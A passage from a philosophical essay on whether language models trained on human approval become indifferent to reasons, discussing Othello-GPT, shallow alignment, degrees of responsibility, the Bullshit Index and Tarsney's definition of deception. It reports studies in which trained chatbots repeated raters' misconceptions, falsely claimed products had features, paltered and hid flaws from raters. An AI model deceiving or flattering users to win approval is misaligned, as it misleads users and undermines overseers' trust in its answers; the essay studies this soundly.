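Coelho Mollo and Millière write that a model trained on records of games only has to predict the next piece of text, but learning the rules is the most efficient way to do that. They cite Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The evidence suggests that it learned to represent the board internally and used this to predict legal moves. Similarly, a model trained on approval can't memorise what raters would think of every possible answer, so if they mostly approve of true answers, it may do better by working out what is true.

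But raters are less consistent than the rules of Othello. Suppose they choose the true answer on nine questions in ten and a popular misconception on the tenth. A model that relies on an assured tone might win 70% of comparisons, while one that works out the truth would win 90%. A model that also learned which misconceptions the raters share, and repeated them, would win every time. Training would therefore strongly reward working out the truth, but it would also give a smaller reward for repeating the raters' misconceptions.

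So even if the reply is right about what training builds, the model could still give bad advice on aspirin. Fein and colleagues found signs of this in reward models that favoured users' mistakes on questions the models could otherwise get right. Overriding a correct answer in this way would be a clearer sign of indifference to good reasons than lacking the answer, because the model could have given the user the real reasons.

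Good answers alone don't show that a model has a truth-finding process, since it might be imitating good arguments. Shanahan says we can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives logical conclusions, because its computations follow the structure of a valid argument. To fully trust the arguments of a language model working alone, we would have to reverse-engineer it and find a mechanism that does the same.

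Shanahan doubts that the model itself could have a mechanism sensitive to truth, because it can't check its words against the world. Othello-GPT is some evidence against this, but Othello is an easy case. A complete list of moves determines where every piece is, whereas what people have written about aspirin doesn't determine how often it causes bleeding.

### Shallow alignment

Millière later raised a more general doubt in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, arguing that preference training only reinforces superficial habits. A model learns to respond in certain ways to prompts like those in its training data, but doesn't learn to weigh conflicting norms. When helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm, its answer depends on which habit the prompt's wording triggers more strongly. This is compatible with Millière's earlier argument, because a model can have the function of stating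 truths and still perform it shallowly.

Millière cites several studies in support. One found that preference training mainly changes the first few words of a model's responses to sensitive prompts. Another found that it makes responses less varied. A third found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds only a minimal transformation on top of them.

People rely on habits too, especially when they are hurried or upset, and con artists take advantage of this. But Millière thinks people are generally harder to fool than models because they can stop, ask which consideration matters more in the situation, and override their first reaction. Doing this repeatedly can also change their habits. If Millière is right, preference training differs from upbringing in an important way, because children who get habits from approval also develop the ability to question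 them, and preference training doesn't give models that ability.

In the aspirin example, this suggests that the model's advice might depend on how the user phrases the question. If an anxious user who asks for reassurance got a different recommendation from one who asks about the evidence, the model would be failing to track reasons, because the evidence is the same for both.

Having a model write out its reasoning first doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Millière tested DeepSeek's R1, a model from early 2025, and found that its written reasoning sometimes included a safety concern that seemed to have little effect on its answer.

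This evidence comes mostly from deliberate attempts to get around safety training, and R1 is far behind the best current models. It is weaker evidence of how models answer ordinary factual questions from people who aren't trying to trick them. Millière is also cautiously hopeful about deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains models to reason about written safety policies before they answer. In early results it reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals, although some attacks still worked. This method also relies partly on approval, because its second stage uses a judge model with access to the policies.

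If preference training is shallow, both sides have a problem. A model's ability to work out what is true would come mostly from its earlier training on text, and raters would only have changed how likely the model is to use that ability. Critics could no longer say that selection for approval explains most of what the model does. Defenders could still say that the model responds to reasons, but the model would have learned to do so mainly from the people who wrote the text, not from its raters.

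## Whether indifference to reasons comes in degrees set by rater competence

It seems unfair to call a model trained by pharmacists exactly as indifferent to reasons as one trained by people who believe outdated advice. A natural compromise is to say that indifference comes in degrees. A recommender that only maximises viewing time would be almost completely indifferent, a model trained by excellent raters would be hardly indifferent, and the raters' competence would determine where other models fall in between. It isn't obvious what these degrees would measure, and there are at least three candidates.

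### Accuracy, robustness and explanation

The simplest candidate measure is accuracy, or how often the answers that raters approve are the well-supported ones. This is close to rater competence. Another is robustness, or how much optimisation pressure a model can undergo before its answers get worse. In the ten-topic example, the model improved overall up to a pressure of about 3 and then declined. A third measure could be explanation, or how far training favoured an answer because of the evidence for it rather than its tone, length or flattery.

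These measures can give different results. Suppose three raters each compare pairs of answers, with one right and one wrong answer in each pair. The first picks whichever answer sounds more assured, which is the right one 90% of the time. The second looks up the evidence for half the pairs and guesses at random on the rest, so is right 75% of the time. The third checks each answer's conclusion against an expert-written key without reading the argument.

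| Rater | Accuracy | Robustness | What explains the choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listener | 90% | Poor, because training can make any answer sound assured | Tone |
| Half-careful rater | 75% | Good, because coin tosses favour neither answer | Evidence in half of them, chance in the rest |
| Clerk | 100% | Perfect for verdicts | The experts' evidence, but only for the verdict |

The half-careful rater is the least accurate, but optimisation removes most of the trained model's errors. If the base policy is right half the time and rewards equal the log-odds of the rater's choices, the trained model is right 75% of the time at optimisation pressure 1 and 96% at pressure 3. The listener is more accurate at first, but once a model has learned to sound assured about everything, the listener's approval no longer favours right answers.

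A model trained on the clerk's approval would always reach the right verdict but could support it with invented statistics, so it could still count as manipulative under the indifference view. Premise 5 of the inheritance argument therefore depends on explanation, which is the hardest of the three to observe.

### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

A theory of moral responsibility might help. In the chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012, first published 1998) ask how sensitive to reasons people must be to be responsible for what they do. They distinguish recognising a reason from reacting to it, which means choosing in accordance with it, and they set a stricter standard for recognition than for reaction.

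Recognition of reasons has to follow an understandable pattern. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, describe Eric, who sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket. If he didn't also see a price of $1,001 or $5,000 as a reason, he would seem not to have understood the first reason.

To count as reacting to reasons, a person must act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible scenario. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* gives the example of Matilda, who is enjoying a dance so much that she would keep waltzing even if she heard that her mother was badly injured and knew she ought to help. But she would stop for $1,000 or more, so she can be responsible for continuing to dance.

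The theory is about what actually produces an action, such as a person's deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, how someone would respond in imagined situations is evidence that they also respond to reasons when they actually act. Changing the evidence given to a language model and checking whether its answer changes can therefore help measure whether the evidence explains the answer.

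Coates and Swenson argue that responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees. Suppose two friends each promise to pick you up at the airport and neither comes. Marcia was depressed, and it would have taken something like a fire or a million dollars to get her off the couch. Thomas was watching a favourite film, and might have come if something duller had been on. Both meet the minimum for responsiveness to reasons, but Thomas is more responsive because much less would have had to change for him to come. Recognition of reasons also comes in degrees, depending on how wide a range of reasons someone notices and how understandable the pattern is.

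For a chatbot that recommends aspirin, the degree of reaction would be how strong the contrary evidence must be before the chatbot changes its recommendation. One model might change its advice after reading a summary of the current guidance, and another only after learning that the user has a bleeding ulcer. The model that recommended methamphetamine despite the warnings of thousands of doctors would score very low. We could measure recognition by asking neutral questions and seeing which kinds of evidence change the model's assessment.

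Fischer and Ravizza's threshold, however, is much too low for deciding whether to trust a chatbot. They keep the demand for reaction weak so that people who knowingly do wrong still count as responsible. A chatbot that recognises the risk of bleeding but would mention it in only one imaginable conversation meets their standard for reaction, yet its advice can't be trusted. Philosophers also disagree about where the threshold should be for people. Coates and Swenson mention Michael McKenna's proposal to require reaction in more than one scenario, but leave the question open.

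### Whether reasons can play a partly decisive role

Klenk's account seems to rule out degrees. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls manipulation "a binary affair" and gives two conditions that influence must both meet to avoid it. The influencer would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed reasons, and if the influencer had chosen another method, it would have revealed reasons too. *Rethinking Manipulation* gives a simpler test: whether revealing reasons "plays a decisive role" in the choice of method.

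A trait with degrees can still produce yes-or-no results in particular cases. Suppose a reward model gives an answer two points for each unit of evidence it shows the user and one point for each unit of assurance. If the qualified "no" on aspirin leads a rival answer by one unit of evidence and trails it by one unit of assurance, it wins by a point because of its evidence. If it trails by three units of assurance instead, it loses by a point, even though the weights are the same. More competent raters would give evidence more weight, so evidence would decide the result more often.

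A critic can object that this model breaks Klenk's second condition even when it shows good evidence, because it would have relied on assurance if assurance had scored higher. But by that standard almost everyone manipulates all the time, since most honest people would resort to something other than reasons in some possible situation. To avoid that result, we need to limit which situations count, and an influencer can rely on reasons in more or fewer of those.

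Klenk also describes manipulators as completely indifferent to how they achieve their goals. This leaves out influencers for whom revealing reasons matters somewhat but isn't decisive, and many trained models may be like this. Placing them on a scale wouldn't settle whether they manipulate. Klenk makes a similar point about the traditional scale from rational persuasion to coercion, with manipulation in between. Dressing up for a job interview is neither persuasion nor coercion, but it doesn't seem manipulative either.

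A defender of the compromise could say that manipulation does not come in degrees, but that some cases are worse than others. Klenk accepts that how wrong manipulation is can vary, and gives the example that it is more acceptable for parents to manipulate young children than older ones. But the variation in that example comes from the context, not from how indifferent the parent is. The defender would also need to claim that influence is less wrong when reasons played a larger part in shaping it.

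### The Bullshit Index

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without regard for its truth, and Klenk draws an analogy between bullshit and manipulation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to put a number on this disregard. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it seems to believe:

index = 1 − |r|

r = ((average p when the model says yes − average p when it says no) / σ) · √(q(1 − q))

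Here p is the probability the model assigns to a statement being true, σ is the standard deviation of p, q is the share of statements the model answers yes to, and r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The index is near 0 when claims closely follow beliefs and near 1 when the two are almost unrelated.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 90% to half of a set of statements and 10% to the other half. If it outputs "yes" only for the likely ones, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also outputs "yes" for half of the unlikely ones, r falls to 0.58 and the index rises to 0.42.

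To estimate p, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its response. They studied the chatbots from their shopping experiment, before and after training on ratings given immediately by simulated shoppers. Training raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

They also varied what information the chatbot had about the cheapest of three products. The table shows how often the version based on Llama 3 claimed that this product had the feature the shopper wanted.

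| What the chatbot knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The association between facts and claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269, while the share of responses with the highest satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth but not much more confused about it. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, training harmed reaction much more than recognition.

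This is good evidence that training on approval can make a model measurably more indifferent to the truth, but weaker evidence that rater competence determines how much, because the shoppers couldn't see the features when they rated the chatbot. To test that, researchers would need to compare models trained with raters of several levels of competence. The chatbot that the same team trained on delayed ratings would be a good place to start.

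### What the index misses

A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes has an r of −1, and so an index of 0. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and use the sign of r to tell lying from sincerity. The index is undefined for a model that answers yes to everything, because the formula requires some no answers. Such a model may be the clearest case of indifference.

The index can also be high for reasons unrelated to indifference. On a separate set of sales and advice scenarios, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987. But every scenario had a known drawback, such as a fund with high risks, so the models' beliefs probably varied little. That would push the correlation towards zero however honest the models were. The paper also lists a correlation of −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini, which would give an index of 0.52. The figure was probably meant to be −0.048, since the other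 entries are also off by a factor of ten.

True but misleading statements are a more serious gap. A chatbot that praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks may make only claims that match its beliefs. Liang and colleagues therefore used another language model to label this behaviour, known as paltering, separately. Paltering was associated with a drop of 0.49 in the quality of shoppers' decisions before training and 0.89 after it, the largest drop among the four kinds of misleading language they studied. The labels are less certain than the index, since people who judged the same texts agreed only slightly better than chance.

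The index also doesn't measure whether a belief rests on good evidence or whether the answer shows that evidence to the user. The model trained on the clerk's approval could score a perfect 0 while inventing statistics. A model that sincerely gave the outdated advice on aspirin would also score well, which is reasonable because its problem is ignorance. The index therefore measures indifference to the truth as the model represents it, which is narrower than indifference to reasons.

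### Problems with a single scale of competence

Even if indifference could be measured perfectly, rater competence may be too complicated to put on one scale. It varies by subject. Coates and Swenson give the example of Tara, who notices things about wine that most people miss, and Jared, who is generally sensible but misses points of etiquette. A pharmacist may be excellent at judging advice on aspirin but poor at judging advice on tenancy law. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) also argues from psychopathy that the capacities to recognise reasons and to react to them each divide into at least two parts. If so, a single score might not describe even one person well. An average over many raters hides even more, including any susceptible users that a model can single out.

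Competence also depends on whose answers the rater is judging. Tarsney (2024) points out in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that people have roughly similar intellectual and communicative abilities, which limits how far they can exploit each other through subtle deception. This limit does not apply to a model that becomes much more skilled than its raters.

Raters whose skill stays fixed could fall behind quickly as a model improves. Suppose the chance of spotting a flaw follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the rater's skill at spotting flaws set against the model's skill at hiding them. A rater who is 2 points ahead spots 88% of flaws. If the model improves by 2 points while the rater's knowledge and effort stay the same, this falls to 50%, and after another 2 points it falls to 12%. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were in a similar position when they judged a trained model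 less accurately than its untrained version.

Tarsney expects made-up facts to become less common as models become more capable, because making things up is largely a failure of capability. Deception, however, should become more serious unless developers prevent it. Progress could therefore remove the mistakes that raters catch most easily while making the others harder to detect. This suggests that raters will need better tools, such as critiques from other models, as the models they judge improve.

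Better raters can also leave users with faults that are harder to notice. Suppose 100 answers each contain one fault, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Lay people notice half of the obvious faults and 5% of the subtle ones, while pharmacists notice 95% and 40%. If training removes every answer whose fault the raters notice, lay raters leave 59 faulty answers and pharmacists leave 16. Lay users would notice the fault in 36% of the answers that lay raters left, but in only 16% of those that pharmacists left.

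The pharmacists still do much more good than harm, because they reduce the number of unnoticed faults from about 38 to 13. But users may trust the pharmacists' model more and so check it less. The model is at least as misleading as the one trained by lay people for anyone who acts on one of the remaining errors.

Finally, the rater's reasons may not be the user's. A pharmacist might approve an answer because it cites the official guidance, but the citation gives a user who distrusts official panels no reason to believe the answer. Klenk describes a similar difficulty with Kelly, who wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden. In the example, the evidence favours Biden, but Bart trusts only information that favours Trump. Kelly therefore appeals to Bart's love of donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party. Klenk isn't sure whether this is manipulation. A rater who thought Biden the better candidate might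 approve of Kelly's argument for its conclusion, even though it shows Bart none of the evidence.

Users can also weigh the same facts differently. One person may fear a stroke more than a serious bleed, while another fears the bleed more. An expert can say how likely each is but has no special authority over which the user should fear more.

### What people would endorse under better conditions

Tarsney defines deception in terms of the user instead of the rater. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move a person's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the relevant information available to humanity and have had enough time to think about it. Tarsney defines manipulation the same way, with choices in place of beliefs.

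Tarsney makes the conditions only semi-ideal so that people can be put in them, at least approximately, to see what they conclude. People have only publicly available information and adequate, not unlimited, time. Tarsney doesn't assume that they reason well about what they read or draw the right conclusions from it.

Answers can meet this standard to different degrees. Suppose a user is 70% confident that daily aspirin would do them more good than harm, but would endorse a confidence of only 10% after reading everything relevant. An answer that raises their confidence to 80% is deceptive, while one that lowers it to 30% closes two-thirds of the gap. We could then define ideal approval as approving whichever answer brings the user closest to the confidence they would endorse, and measure raters by how often they do this.

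That would solve some of the problems with competence. Each question and each user would have a separate standard, so a rater's skill in one subject wouldn't count as skill in another. The standard also wouldn't change as models become more persuasive, even if raters find it harder to apply.

But semi-ideal conditions don't guarantee good reasons. Of the four parts of rater competence, they supply evidence, time and much of the knowledge, but they don't change motives. Someone who badly wants aspirin to work could read all the trials and still endorse taking it. By Tarsney's standard, an answer that encouraged this person to take aspirin would be neither deceptive nor manipulative. Tarsney accepts results like this to avoid paternalism. A standard based on what people ought to believe would allow a system to hide evidence about vaccine side effects to keep people believing, correctly, that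 vaccines are generally safe.

The standard also judges influence by its results, not its means. Gorin's Candidate Green gives voters good arguments for policies they might well endorse on reflection, but her real aim isn't to inform the public. Tarsney's definition would not count her speeches as deceptive about those policies, while the indifference view still counts her as a manipulator. So the definition is a better way to measure accuracy but is little help with explanation.

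Berger (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, makes the related criticism that definitions based on behaviour, like Tarsney's, give researchers little guidance on which internal mechanisms to look for. Berger proposes that a system deceives strategically when it causes a false belief, represents that belief as false, and acts as it does because it aims to produce the belief. These states need only play the right role in guiding behaviour, so even a thermostat can have very simple versions of them. This definition comes closer to measuring what explains a system's behaviour, but it leaves out pure indifference, because it doesn't cover a model that would say anything to win approval without representing it as true or false.

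Measuring what people would endorse also takes a lot of human work. Tarsney estimates at least thousands of hours to test one model properly, and so proposes "defensive systems", AI systems trained to detect misleading statements and add context to them. Developers could train these systems on the conclusions people reach after long inquiry, or on scores from evaluators who have investigated the question themselves. In the second case, human approval again decides what the system learns, and the first four premises of the inheritance argument have to hold for the defensive system too.

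Tarsney's standard therefore mostly restates the gap between approval and reasons rather than removing it. The restatement is still useful, because part of the gap becomes the difference between what people approve immediately and what they endorse after looking into the question. A developer could measure that difference on a few hundred questions, and again as the model becomes more persuasive.
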